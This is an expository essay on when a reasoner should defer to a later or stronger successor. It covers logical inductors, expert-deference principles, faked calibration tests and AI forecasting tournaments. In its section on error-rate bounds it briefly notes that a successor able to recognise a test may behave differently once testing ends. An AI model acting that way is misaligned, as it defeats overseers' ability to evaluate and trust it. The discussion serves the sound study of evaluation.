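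The post suggests that the definition is too strict. No program could produce the string on which the trader wins, because an inductor's limiting prices for the beginnings of any computable string stay above some fixed positive amount. One proposed fix is to ignore gains that occur only in a set of possible worlds that has probability zero. Another is to require the trader's wealth to grow to infinity and stay high, since this trader is down $1 most of the time on its winning string.

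A commenter doubts that the second remedy would work. He sketches a trader that buys longer and longer combinations of claims, spending half a dollar, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. It chooses each combination so that a share costs no more than the amount it is spending, so it gets at least one share each time and spends no more than $1 in total. If all the claims are true, its wealth grows without limit and never falls back.

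This result counts more against the definition of exploitation than against the limiting beliefs, because the trader wins only on a string that nobody could specify. It does not affect Self-Trust for the days that a program can calculate. Prices are still changing on those days, so a trader that buys a share for a dollar may have to sell it back for less.

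## Is the lack of a winning bet a reason to believe?

Self-Trust describes how a reasoner that no trader can exploit will treat its later prices, but it doesn't show that those prices are accurate. Traders may fail to profit from a price because it is accurate, or because none of them can tell whether it is too high or too low. Similarly, a reader may find no fault in a long proof because it is sound, or because they missed the mistake.

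### Objections that a trader could use

The best case for deferring is that the later self should come to account for any objection the reasoner could raise now. Suppose today's inductor has a quick method for picking out claims that it expects to overprice a million days from now. A trader could wait until that day, when it would have at least as much computing time as it has now, and use the same method to find and sell those claims. If the overpricing never stopped and the claims were eventually settled, the trader could win without limit, so the later prices must eventually take the objection into account.

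Yudkowsky calls this relation between two reasoners epistemic efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to you in a domain if you can't predict the direction of its errors there. For example, a system far more capable than any human might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But nobody should expect it to overestimate the number by 10%, because it could follow the reasoning behind that expectation and correct its estimate.

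The entry compares this to the stock market. The prices of heavily traded shares can be badly wrong and sometimes correct sharply, but someone who claims to predict 10% monthly changes in large companies' share prices is almost certainly mistaken.

According to the Arbital entry, an efficient agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people use. If people had a true hypothesis that the agent could not represent, they could sometimes out-predict it. An inductor's later self meets a version of this condition, because every trader that can bet against today's prices can also bet against the later ones, though a successor with a different design might not meet it. One commenter on the entry objects that efficiency amounts to being smarter than people in every way, whereas most discussions concern systems that are smarter only in some ways.

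Another reader offers a proof that any superintelligence would be efficient. The assumptions are that the system corrects every bias it knows about and that it predicts its own remaining errors better than people can. The system would then have already found and corrected any bias that people could predict. But the second assumption is close to the conclusion, since it rules out the possibility that people know something about the system's errors that the system doesn't.

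The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* applies a similar idea to a program's estimates of its own errors. The program is a heuristic estimator, G, which estimates a mathematical quantity Y from a set of arguments Π. One way to formalise the "principle of unpredictable errors" is to require that G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0, which means that when G estimates its own error from the same arguments, the answer should be zero. The Center also found important drawbacks in this formula.

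### Errors in an unknown direction

Efficiency doesn't imply accuracy. Demski points out in *Reflective Bayesianism* that a person can believe they are miscalibrated without thinking they err in any particular direction. Suppose you are certain that when a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain, the true frequency is either 60% or 100%, and you think the two are equally likely. You know her figure is wrong, but your own credence in rain should still be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8.

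A reasoner with a price for every claim cannot stay neutral about a later price. If it expects a later price of 80 cents to be neither too high nor too low on average, then it values the share at 80 cents supposing that will be the price, as Reflection requires. Having no objection that the later price is too high or too low on average is therefore enough to justify adopting it, although the reasoner may still think the price is probably far from the truth.

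The later self can't take one kind of objection into account. Let the nth claim be that the inductor's price for that same claim on day f(n) will be below 50 cents. If that price is exactly 50 cents, the claim is false, so today's inductor can know that the later price would be too high. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for this by stating Self-Trust with a condition that takes effect gradually over a narrow range just above p, rather than a sharp condition that the later price is above p. The inductor gives the claim almost no chance if it supposes that the later price is exactly 50 cents, but about a 50% chance if it supposes only that the price is extremely close to 50 cents.

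### What the traders guarantee about accuracy

When a claim is settled, its shares pay out or become worthless, which connects prices to the truth. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about this connection, all concerning the price of the nth claim on day n. One of them, about calibration, applies when the inductor prices infinitely many claims on a list at about 80 cents. If the proportion of those claims that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%.

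A forecaster can fake calibration. Suppose she has made 100 predictions at 80% and only 70 have come true. She can add 50 claims she knows to be true, also at 80%, so that 120 of her 150 predictions, or 80%, are correct.

Recurring Unbiasedness is a stronger theorem that excludes such tricks if a quick program can spot them. It covers any list of decidable claims, meaning claims that the axioms either prove or refute. Let eᵢ be the price of the ith claim on day i, minus 1 if the claim is true and minus 0 if it is false. Let wᵢ be a weight between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to infinity. The theorem concerns the average error

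(w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

This average comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero. The weights can select any part of the list that a quick program can pick out, even if the program uses the market's own prices. For example, they could select every claim priced above 50 cents. If the program could identify the forecaster's 50 padded claims, the weights could also select those, which would expose her underpricing.

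Errors can come close to zero infinitely often and still be large in between. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a list they call "clusters", whose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in a block are either all true or all false, depending on whether a certain digit of π is even. That digit is so far along that the inductor has to assign probabilities to the whole block long before anyone could compute the answer.

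If no quick method can predict these digits, the right price for each claim is 50 cents. But each block is more than nine times as long as all the earlier blocks combined. At the end of a true block, more than 90% of the claims so far are true, so the average price has been more than 40 cents too low. At the end of the next false block, it has been more than 40 cents too high. The average error crosses zero between these points, as the theorem requires, but it never converges to zero. Someone who checked the record at the end of a block would think a sensible forecaster was badly biased.

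Traders can't profit from the swings, since they don't know which way the next block will go. They can still keep the price near 50 cents by betting on one claim at a time and waiting for the result before they bet again. About half of those claims are true, so if the price were often 60 cents, a trader who sold at that price would gain about 10 cents per share on average. Garrabrant and colleagues use this kind of strategy to prove that the inductor's price for the nth claim on day n approaches 50 cents. So the poor record is compatible with prices as good as any quick method could achieve.

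A second theorem, Unbiasedness From Feedback, guarantees that the average error does converge to zero when the selected claims are far enough apart that a quick program can work out how each one turned out before the inductor prices the next. Someone who forecasts the next day's weather every day gets this feedback, but if they forecast the weather a century ahead instead, they will make about 36,500 forecasts before learning whether the first was right.

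This is a serious limitation for a reasoner that wants to rely on its later self. It would gain most from deferring on hard questions, and those may arrive much faster than earlier ones are settled. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that when the frequency of truth doesn't converge and feedback is poor, the inductor's prices might be "pure guesswork". The clusters example avoids this problem only because patient traders find a stable frequency in it.

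"Unbiased" also means that no trader in the class can find a bias to exploit. If each claim is that its own price today will be below 80 cents, the prices approach 80 cents, and the proportion of true claims comes close to 80% infinitely often. A trader with more computing time than those in the class could tell which claims were true.

Like Self-Trust, these theorems concern only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if you change an inductor's prices on any finite number of days, the result is still an inductor. For example, you could set every price to zero on day 23. The prices would eventually recover, but that would not help anyone who had to act on them that day.

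### Questions that are never settled

Both unbiasedness theorems require claims that the axioms can prove or disprove, but Self-Trust does not. A trader that buys a share today and resells it later is paid the later price whether or not anyone ever learns if the claim is true. An inductor therefore comes to defer to its later prices even on questions where those prices will never be checked against the truth.

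Traders still partly constrain these prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the axioms prove that at least one of two claims is true but don't prove either of them. If the claims cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. Once the proof appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every possible world that remains, although neither claim will ever be settled. The two prices must eventually add up to at least $1 to prevent such profits.

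Like the price of ZFC's consistency, an unsettled claim's price can't converge to zero or $1, but its limit may be very close to either. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit is at least C × 2^(−k) dollars away from both, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out the claim, and C is a fixed positive number. For a 20-bit program, that minimum distance is about a millionth of C. If the axioms imply nothing about a claim, one inductor may settle near 10 cents and another near 90 cents, and no trader in the class could exploit either. Both would defer to their own later prices, and at least one would end up far from the truth.

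### Approval by one's own standards

An inductor's confidence in its later prices is part of its present prices. The argument therefore looks circular, because the reasoner is using its own standards to certify its successor.

Approval of this kind is easy to get. Suppose one forecaster is 70% confident of rain and another is 90% confident. We can score them with the logarithmic penalty from the two-coin example, where lower is better. The first forecaster expects a penalty of 0.88 for herself and 1.10 for her rival. The second expects 0.47 for himself and 0.64 for her. Each concludes that their own credence is better, so passing its owner's test is no evidence that a credence is accurate. *Epistemic modesty* (2017) discusses a difficult case of this kind, in which you disagree with someone exactly as intelligent, rational and well-informed as you are.

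In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski considers a Bayesian who goes further and concludes that no other starting probabilities could be better than her own. He replies that her test only works on alternatives whose probabilities she can see. She can still believe that someone knows more than she does without knowing what that person thinks. She can therefore have reason, by her own standards, to abandon her opinion, just as an inductor that prices a digit of π at 10 cents defers to whatever it will conclude later.

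The main reply to the circularity objection is that a reasoner can only use its own standards. Even if someone offers it an independent test of its successor, it still has to judge whether the test is good. Mathematicians are in a similar position. Demski notes that set theory can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, but the people who use it believe it is consistent, and would stop using it if they seriously doubted this.

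This reply shows that the circularity is unavoidable, so it can't be a special fault of self-trust. But self-approval still isn't evidence, because every inductor comes to trust its later self, even one whose prices someone has ruined for the first million days. An outsider learns from this trust only that the reasoner is an inductor.

Demski also rejects the argument "if I thought I weren't calibrated, I would adjust my beliefs, so I must be calibrated". Someone who thinks they are miscalibrated might not know which way to adjust. If they do know, they should make the correction rather than conclude that none is needed. The case for trusting an inductor's later prices has the same form, but it is stronger because traders actually push the prices towards the correction, though only for errors they can detect.

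### Do the bets add anything?

In the comments on *Reflective Bayesianism*, a reader argues that the betting argument is unnecessary. We consider polynomial-time traders fair because we think a reasoner can eventually learn whatever those traders can work out, and we think so because we have an algorithm that does it. We could therefore have asked what a reasoner can realistically know, without mentioning bets.

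Demski replies that the criterion came first, and that the algorithm followed soon afterwards from the idea of avoiding these losses. He argues that without the criterion, the algorithm's good properties would be a list with no explanation of why they go together. But he says that philosophers now tend to find betting arguments too pragmatic and prefer arguments that start from the desire to be correct.

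The reader also doubts that an inductor fully trusts itself. The reader argues that an inductor has beliefs about a certain program but doesn't know that the program is its own, so it trusts that program only as it would trust any other inductor. Demski accepts that this is a philosophical problem but doesn't think much depends on it. The comparison also overlooks that traders in an inductor's market can resell shares at that inductor's later prices but not at another's.

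Demski's reply explains why the criterion is useful, but it doesn't give an independent reason to consider these traders the right judges. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* describes the choice of polynomial time as "rather arbitrary", and a different limit would let different traders bet. The criterion guarantees that these traders can't exploit the prices, but this connects the prices to the truth only for questions that are settled. A reasoner that wants a stronger reason to follow its successor's opinions has to consider how accurate those opinions are likely to be.

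## When is it better to decide by a stronger reasoner's opinions than by one's own?

You can expect someone's opinions to be more accurate than yours without knowing what they are. Suppose you want to know whether a distant digit of π is a 7, and your credence is 0.1. An expert has a fast but unreliable program for computing the digit. You both think it gives the right digit 70% of the time and that its mistakes are equally likely to be any of the other nine digits. If the program gives a 7, her credence will be 0.7. Otherwise it will be a ninth of 0.3, or 1/30. You think there is a 10% chance that the program will give a 7, so you expect her credence to average 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1/30 = 0.1, the same as yours.

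You should still expect to be more accurate if you adopt the expert's credence. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If you keep your own credence, your expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If you adopt the expert's, it is 0.21 when the program gives a 7 and about 0.032 when it doesn't, for an overall expected error of about 0.05.

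Your decisions improve too. Suppose someone will offer to sell you, for 40 cents, a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. The share is worth 10 cents by your own credence, so you would decline the offer and gain nothing. If you decide by the expert's credence, you will buy only when the program gives a 7, which makes the share worth 70 cents. You then gain 30 cents on average, and this happens one time in ten, so the offer is worth 3 cents to you.

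Suppose the expert still trusts the program 70% of the time, but you think the program is right only half the time. The table compares your expectations in the two cases.

| | You keep your own credence | You follow the expert, and agree with her about the program | You follow the expert, but think she is overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.077 |
| Value of the offer at 40 cents | 0 | 3 cents | 1 cent |
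| Value of the offer at 60 cents | 0 | 1 cent | −1 cent |

Following the overconfident expert would still reduce your squared error, but you would buy shares at 60 cents that you think are worth 50 cents. So an expert can be more accurate than you by a common measure and still be a worse guide to some decisions.

### Experts who doubt their own expertise

Reflection, the principle of adopting whatever credence the expert turns out to have, would rule out the overconfident expert. But Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that it also rules out experts who deserve deference but are "modest", meaning less than certain that their own opinion is the expert one.

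For example, suppose two doctors, Ann and Ben, have examined the same scan, and exactly one of them, the expert, has read it properly. Ann is 90% confident that she is the expert, Ben is 80% confident that he is, and you think each is equally likely to be. Suppose also that the expert is 90% confident that Ann is the expert. Only Ann has that opinion, so on this supposition you should be certain that she is the expert. Reflection would require you to be only 90% confident.

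The same thing happens with any modest expert, because supposing what the expert thinks gives you information that the expert lacks. So nobody can satisfy Reflection while leaving open that the expert is modest. You still have good reason to defer in the doctor example, because whichever doctor is the expert is at least 80% confident of the right answer, and you are only 50% confident.

A popular repair, New Reflection, supplies the missing information. Given that the expert has particular opinions, you adopt the ones the expert would have after learning that those opinions are the expert's. If Ann learned that her own opinions were the expert's, she would become as certain as you are that she is the expert.

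This repair is too weak, because New Reflection constrains only what you think of the opinions the expert would have after learning who the expert is, not what you think of the expert's actual opinions. Suppose each doctor in the example is instead 80% confident that the other one read the scan properly. The expert, whoever it is, then favours the wrong answer. If you let the expert place an even $1 bet for you on which doctor is the expert, you will lose every time, although you would break even on average by choosing for yourself. But either doctor would still become certain of the truth on learning who the expert was, so you satisfy New Reflection, and it lets you defer to the expert even though you know the expert's actual opinion favours the wrong answer.

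### Total Trust

In *Evidence*, Dorst keeps the expert's actual opinions but uses minimum credences instead of exact ones. If the expert in the original example is exactly 20% confident that it is Ann, then the expert is Ben, and your credence that it is Ann should fall to zero. But if you suppose only that the expert is at least 20% confident that it is Ann, both doctors remain possible and your credence stays at 50%. Dorst argues that learning such a minimum can't count against a claim if the expert's credences track the truth, since it can only suggest that the expert is more confident than you thought.

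He calls the resulting principle Simple Trust. Given that the expert's credence in a claim is at least t, your own credence should be at least t. You don't need to predict the expert's exact credence to use the principle. If you are 90% sure that the expert is at least 90% confident of something, you should be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confident of it.

Dorst's full principle, Trust, applies the same rule to the credences that you and the expert have conditional on any further fact. He conjectured that anyone who satisfied it would want the expert's opinions to settle all their decisions. Dorst and colleagues later found a counterexample with three possible outcomes, to which you assign probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet wins $29 in the first outcome, loses $3 in the second and loses $13 in the third, so you expect to lose 26 cents on average. The expert has one of three sets of probabilities,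 which give the bet an expected gain of $6.90, $0.30 or $0.60. You satisfy Trust for every claim about the outcomes, but you know that the expert will favour a bet you would rather refuse.

Their solution is to cover quantities as well as claims. An estimate of a quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Total Trust requires that, given that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, your own estimate be at least t. In symbols,

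E(X | S(X) ≥ t) ≥ t for every quantity X and number t,

where E stands for your estimates and S for the expert's. In the counterexample, X is the profit on the bet. The expert's estimate is sure to be at least 30 cents and yours is minus 26 cents, so Total Trust fails.

Dorst and colleagues also work out which experts can pass this test. Each opinion the expert might have must be a weighted average of what someone with that opinion would think after learning that it was the expert's, and the other opinions that this person thinks the expert might have. Ann's original credence of 90% in herself is an average of 100% and Ben's 20%, with weights of 7/8 and 1/8. In the anti-expert version, her 20% would have to be an average of 100% and Ben's 80%, which is impossible because both are higher than 20%. Your own opinions must also be an average of the expert's possible opinions. The three-outcome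 bet fails this condition, since an average of three expected gains can't be a loss.

### Why accuracy and good decisions go together

Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to each of two other conditions. The first, which they call Value, is that you expect to do at least as well in any decision by using the expert's opinions to choose the best option as by using your own. The second is that you expect the expert's estimate of any quantity to be at least as accurate as yours, by every reasonable measure of accuracy.

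The overconfident expert shows why Value requires Total Trust. When she estimates the share's payoff at 70 cents, you estimate it at 50. If someone offered you a choice between the share and a fixed 60 cents, and you decided by the expert's opinions, you would take the share exactly when you think it is worth only 50 cents. You would do better to take the 60 cents every time. Any failure of Total Trust at a threshold t allows a similar offer, with a fixed sum slightly below t.

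Conversely, suppose Total Trust holds and you must choose between options A and B. The expert favours A when her estimate of A's value minus B's is at least zero. By Total Trust, your estimate of that difference in those cases is also at least zero, so you are content to take A. The same reasoning applies when she favours B. Following her is therefore at least as good as always taking A or always taking B. The proof for more than two options is longer and uses the condition about weighted averages.

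A measure of accuracy can be seen as a summary of how well a credence would guide many small decisions. Suppose you buy a $1 share in a claim whenever your credence c is above the price, and the price is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1. If the claim is true, you miss a profit whenever the price is above c, and your average loss is (1 − c)²/2 dollars. If the claim is false, you lose the price of every share you buy, which averages c²/2 dollars per offer. Either way, your average loss is half your squared error. When you agreed with the expert about the program, following her reduced your expected squared error by 0.04, which is worth 2 cents per offer.

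Other measures of accuracy give some prices more weight than others. If following the expert doesn't hurt at any price, it can't make you less accurate by any of these measures. If it hurts at some price, a measure that puts nearly all its weight there will show a loss of accuracy, even if squared error doesn't. One of Dorst and colleagues' two proofs uses a version of this idea that Catrin Campbell-Moore extended from credences to estimates.

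The equivalence therefore depends on accepting many measures of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues accept any measure by which each person expects their own estimate to be more accurate than any other particular number. Some philosophers think squared error is the only reasonable measure, and on that view you could expect an expert to be more accurate than you without wanting to follow her.

Dorst and colleagues show that if the expert is your own later self, a bookie who must fix the options for both days in advance can guarantee a profit from you exactly when Value fails. A bookie can exploit violations of Reflection in much the same way. But Value also applies to experts whose opinions you will never adopt, and a bookie can't exploit you this way for ignoring a good one. The argument from accuracy still gives you a reason to listen to her.

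### What the equivalence doesn't settle

Value compares following the expert every time with never following her. You may do better than either by listening to her and then adjusting. Suppose a doctor's test confirms a disease in a quarter of cases, rules it out in another quarter, and is inconclusive in the rest. After an inconclusive result, she is 60% confident that the disease is present, but you think she should be 50% confident. You expect the disease to be present in two-thirds of the cases where her credence is at least 60%, and in one-third of the cases where it is at most 60%. You therefore satisfy Total Trust on this question, as Dorst and colleagues show with a structurally identical example. But if she reports a credence of exactly 60%, you should use 50%.

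This kind of deference applies to a particular question. You might trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. The equivalence between Total Trust and greater expected accuracy holds even for a single quantity. Dorst and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that Total Trust is also equivalent to Value question by question.

Value also measures every outcome by your own goals, so a successor with better beliefs but different goals could satisfy Total Trust and still make terrible choices for you.

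The Self-Trust theorem has nearly the same form as Simple Trust. It replaces the expert's credence with a logical inductor's later price and allows an error that vanishes in the long run. This comparison is an inference from the two statements, not a result in either paper. Both principles avoid conditioning on an exact later credence, for related reasons. A modest expert's exact credence can reveal who the expert is, and the exact later price can reveal whether a claim about that price is true.

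Self-Trust, like Simple Trust, concerns one claim at a time, so it doesn't imply Value. It may be easy to extend it to combinations of claims, because a trader can buy and resell a bundle of shares in the same way as a single share. If so, an inductor would come to expect better decisions from its later prices than from today's. But Total Trust describes how your opinions relate to your beliefs about the expert, and those beliefs can be wrong, so someone who believes everything a fraud tells them can satisfy Total Trust towards the fraud.

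### A successor with new concepts

Total Trust assumes that you and the expert assign credences to the same possibilities. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives an example in which this fails. You open a weather app and learn that a hurricane has a 30% chance of striking London on Thursday. The usual Bayesian model of deference requires you to have already had a credence in a hurricane, conditional on the app reporting 30%, but you may never have considered the possibility. Roussos points out that experts regularly discuss things that novices have never heard of.

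He proposes letting the expert's report directly constrain your new credences, much as Jeffrey's rule does with a glimpse of a scarf. This can work even for claims you had never considered, but it only covers how to respond once you have the report. To decide whether to hand over to a successor, you need an opinion before then.

A reasoner can still defer to a successor that has new concepts on questions the reasoner can already state. For example, a reasoner whose only model is a fair coin can't formulate "the digits alternate", but it can formulate "the next digit is a 1" and satisfy Total Trust towards a successor on that question. The case is harder when the successor's concepts reveal new outcomes that matter to the reasoner.

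In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) use the term "awareness growth" for the discovery of possibilities a reasoner hadn't thought of. For example, a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control an invasive cactus asks whether the moth will eat the cactus, but hasn't thought that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Her awareness would grow if she discovered that possibility.

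They argue that no general rule determines how your old credences should change when your awareness grows. One proposed rule, Reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between them fixed. But suppose you wonder whether your partner and your friend are having an affair or are just warm friends. If you then realise they might be meeting to organise a surprise party, an affair may seem less likely relative to friendship than before. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples from Anna Mahtani by arguing that we need a theory of how a person's set of possibilities changes before we can define a rule for extending their credences to the new set.

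Steele and Stefánsson defend a rule for people who expect their awareness to grow. Suppose you are deciding whether to go to the beach, and the only weather you can think of is sunny or cloudy. You suspect you have missed a possibility, which is in fact mist. You give sunny and cloudy weather 40% each and leave 20% for "something else". Their rule, Awareness Reflection, requires each of these credences to equal the average of the credences you expect to have once you know what the missing possibility is. If you expected to give the missing possibility either 30% or 50%, with equal probability, you should raise your credence in "something else" from 20% to 40% now.

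The argument for the rule is that if you expect your credence to rise, and don't expect to become less rational, you should raise it now. Steele and Stefánsson also offer a Dutch book argument. Such a rule can affect important decisions. For example, a policymaker might reject a plan to slow climate change by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth because of what she might have missed, even though she favours the plan in every scenario she can describe.

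Some philosophers and economists doubt that anyone can evaluate "something else" in this way. Laurie Paul doubts that people can assess outcomes unfamiliar to them, except for the value of discovering what they are like. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø suggest that such an assessment reflects how much a person likes surprises. Steele and Stefánsson reply that ordinary decisions also involve vague possibilities. For example, a cyclist can take account of "some unusual road incident" without imagining a specific one, such as a flock of swooping magpies.

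When someone suspects they have overlooked a possibility, learning about mist only divides what "something else" already covered. Steele and Stefánsson accept this description, which an orthodox Bayesian might use to argue that no new theory is needed. But a person who doesn't suspect they have overlooked anything has no "something else" to divide, and Awareness Reflection can't help them prepare for what they will learn.

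Awareness Reflection is also too weak to justify deference, because it constrains only averages. In the anti-expert example, you are 50% confident that the expert is Ann. The expert's credence in Ann is 20% if the expert is Ann and 80% if not, so its average matches your credence even though the expert always leans toward the wrong answer. Deference doesn't require matching averages either. In the original example, your credence in Ann is 50% and you expect the expert's to average 55%, but you should still defer.

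To prefer a more aware successor's decisions to your own, you must also expect it to have higher credence in claims when they are true, including claims you can't yet formulate. You can't check this by listing its possible opinions, as you could with Ann and Ben. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that past surprises can guide your expectations about new ones. Their policymaker might be pessimistic about the unknown effects of reflecting sunlight because the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were often harmful.

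## Can a track record justify trusting a successor built differently?

Traders can read an outside system's answers, bet on them at the inductor's prices, and wait to learn whether the answers were right, even though they can't resell shares to that system.

Suppose a stronger system answers a series of yes-or-no mathematical questions and gets 90% right. Someone adds each answer to the statements the inductor receives, early enough for traders to use it. At first the inductor prices every claim at 50 cents, whatever the answer. One trader starts with $1 and bets 80% of its money on each answer being correct, waiting for the result before it bets again. A correct answer multiplies its money by 1.8 and a wrong one by 0.2, so 18 correct answers out of 20 turn its dollar into about $1,570.

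As this trader gets richer, its bets grow and move the price more. At that rate, a trader that started with a billionth of the money in the market would typically need about 56 questions to multiply its money a billionfold. The trader never risks more than its original dollar, so it can't keep winning forever against an inductor, and the prices must eventually reflect the system's answers.

This argument is a reconstruction that goes further than Demski's own remarks. He says, relying on an unpublished theorem, that two inductors will eventually have reason to trust each other on questions where they get enough feedback. He sees no reason for one inductor to trust another on claims that the axioms never settle, even if the other has thought for vastly longer. This is because bets on such claims never pay out.

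Demski also notes that an inductor's trust in itself is trust in a mathematical definition. It does not extend to whatever the computer running the inductor outputs tomorrow, because something like a cosmic ray could corrupt the computation. The inductor has to learn from experience how reliable the physical machine is, as it would with any other outside system.

An inductor can trust a system selectively. If the system is good at questions about prime numbers and no better than chance at others, some traders will bet on its answers only when the question is about primes, and the prices will follow its answers only on those questions. This works when a quick program can tell the two kinds of question apart.

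### Passing a test without knowing anything

A track record is poor evidence if an ignorant forecaster could have produced it. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a method that lets a weather forecaster who knows no meteorology be calibrated in the long run, with high probability, whatever the weather turns out to be.

She does need to randomise. If her forecasts were predictable, the weather could ruin her record by being dry whenever she said 50% or more and wet whenever she said less. One simple method uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a separate record for each. If one of these records is exactly right so far, or still empty, she uses that forecast. Otherwise she chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts, such as 60% and 70%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. Such a pair must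 exist, because it can't rain too seldom after a forecast of 0% or too often after a forecast of 100%.

She then chooses between the two at random, with odds that depend on the size of the past errors. Rain hurts her record if she chose 60% and helps it if she chose 70%, and a dry day does the reverse. The errors largely cancel, which leaves her calibrated to within about ten percentage points, and smaller steps would bring her closer. This kind of deception also takes little computation. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that for every calibration test, there is a polynomial-time method that fools it.

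In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved that other tests have the same weakness. Suppose a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and has at least a 95% chance of passing any forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are. Then some randomised method with no knowledge of the future has at least a 95% chance of passing it on every possible sequence of weather.

We can see why by treating the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who controls the weather. If the opponent had to reveal the probabilities first, the forecaster, moving second, could announce them and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, moving second gives no advantage in a finite game if both players can randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that does equally well without knowing the probabilities.

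Some theorists have avoided this result by using tests that may never produce a verdict. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) object that these tests are computationally infeasible. Some of the tests also depend on the axiom of choice or the continuum hypothesis, which are assumptions about infinite sets.

### Tests that are hard to fake

Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on how much computing the ignorant forecaster needs. Fortnow and Vohra describe a test that she can pass only by solving prime factorisation, a problem most experts consider very hard. The test treats wet and dry days as ones and zeros that encode a number followed by a list of possible prime factors. She fails only if the list is the correct factorisation and, after seeing the number, she gave that list too low a probability, say less than 5%.

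For example, if the first days spell out 8,051 and the next ones spell out its factors, 97 and 83, she fails if she gave that continuation less than a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will rarely fail, because when she gives the correct factors less than a 5% chance, they have less than a 5% chance of appearing.

An ignorant forecaster who wants to pass whatever happens must give at least 5% to the correct factors of every number. But anyone could then factor a number by drawing continuations at random from her forecasts, which would take about 20 attempts on average. No one knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. The tester can quickly check the factors by multiplying them and confirming that they are prime. Fortnow and Vohra also give a more demanding test, based on interactive proofs, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving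 every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

These tests let a weak tester detect an ignorant forecaster with far more computing power, provided the forecaster can't solve the hard problem. A successor that could factor large numbers might pass the factoring test while knowing nothing about the weather. Sandroni's theorem shows that no test of this kind can screen out an ignorant forecaster with unlimited computing power.

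Fortnow and Vohra also prove that for any limit on a forecaster's computing time, there is a test that every forecaster within the limit eventually fails. To build a test for a single forecaster, the tester runs the forecaster's program and picks, each day, an outcome the forecaster considers no more likely than the alternative. After 20 days, the forecaster has given the resulting sequence less than a one-in-a-million chance, and she fails the test if that sequence occurs. Building the test takes somewhat more computing time than the forecaster uses, so a reasoner can't build one for a successor it can't simulate.

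In mathematics, though, it is hard to say what would count as an ignorant forecaster. A system that passes the factoring test by factoring can factor, and that may be all the tester wanted to know. Passing does not show that the system also understands the weather.

The trader at the start of this section tests the system differently, by comparing its answers with a price. No ignorant method can be sure of beating the price, because if each outcome occurs with the probability that the price implies, every bet breaks even on average. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply, because a true expert can fail this test too. If the price already reflects everything she knows, a trader who follows her will win nothing.

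### What 3,000 correct answers show

A tester can also ask questions with definite answers and count the mistakes. Suppose a successor correctly answers all of 3,000 questions drawn at random from a large collection. If its error rate on the collection were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. The calculation is the same no matter how the successor works or how much computing power it has.

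An error rate of 0.1% may still be too high if a single mistake would be disastrous. A successor with that error rate has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in its next 3,000 answers. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million correct answers in a row. The bound also fails if the tester tries many systems and keeps one that passes. Among 20 systems that each have an error rate of 0.1%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will answer all 3,000 questions correctly.

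The bound covers only questions drawn in the same way as the tested ones, and this is its most serious limit. Suppose 99% of later questions come from the same collection and 1% are of a new kind. If the successor gets all the new ones wrong, its overall error rate could be about 1.1%, or 11 times the bound. Testers also need to know the correct answers, so their collection will tend to leave out the questions they most need help with. And if the successor can recognise a test, it may answer differently when the test is over.

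### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments give AI systems a track record on questions whose answers nobody knew in advance. The online forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems predict the same events. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the top two places and a system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the summer Cup, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

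These were specialised systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simpler bot, which Metaculus runs on the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet, ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring, placing it in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, which puts it in the bottom half of that group.

Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Metaculus makes a more careful comparison in a separate tournament, FutureEval, where ten professional forecasters compete as a team against the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each season. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

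| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
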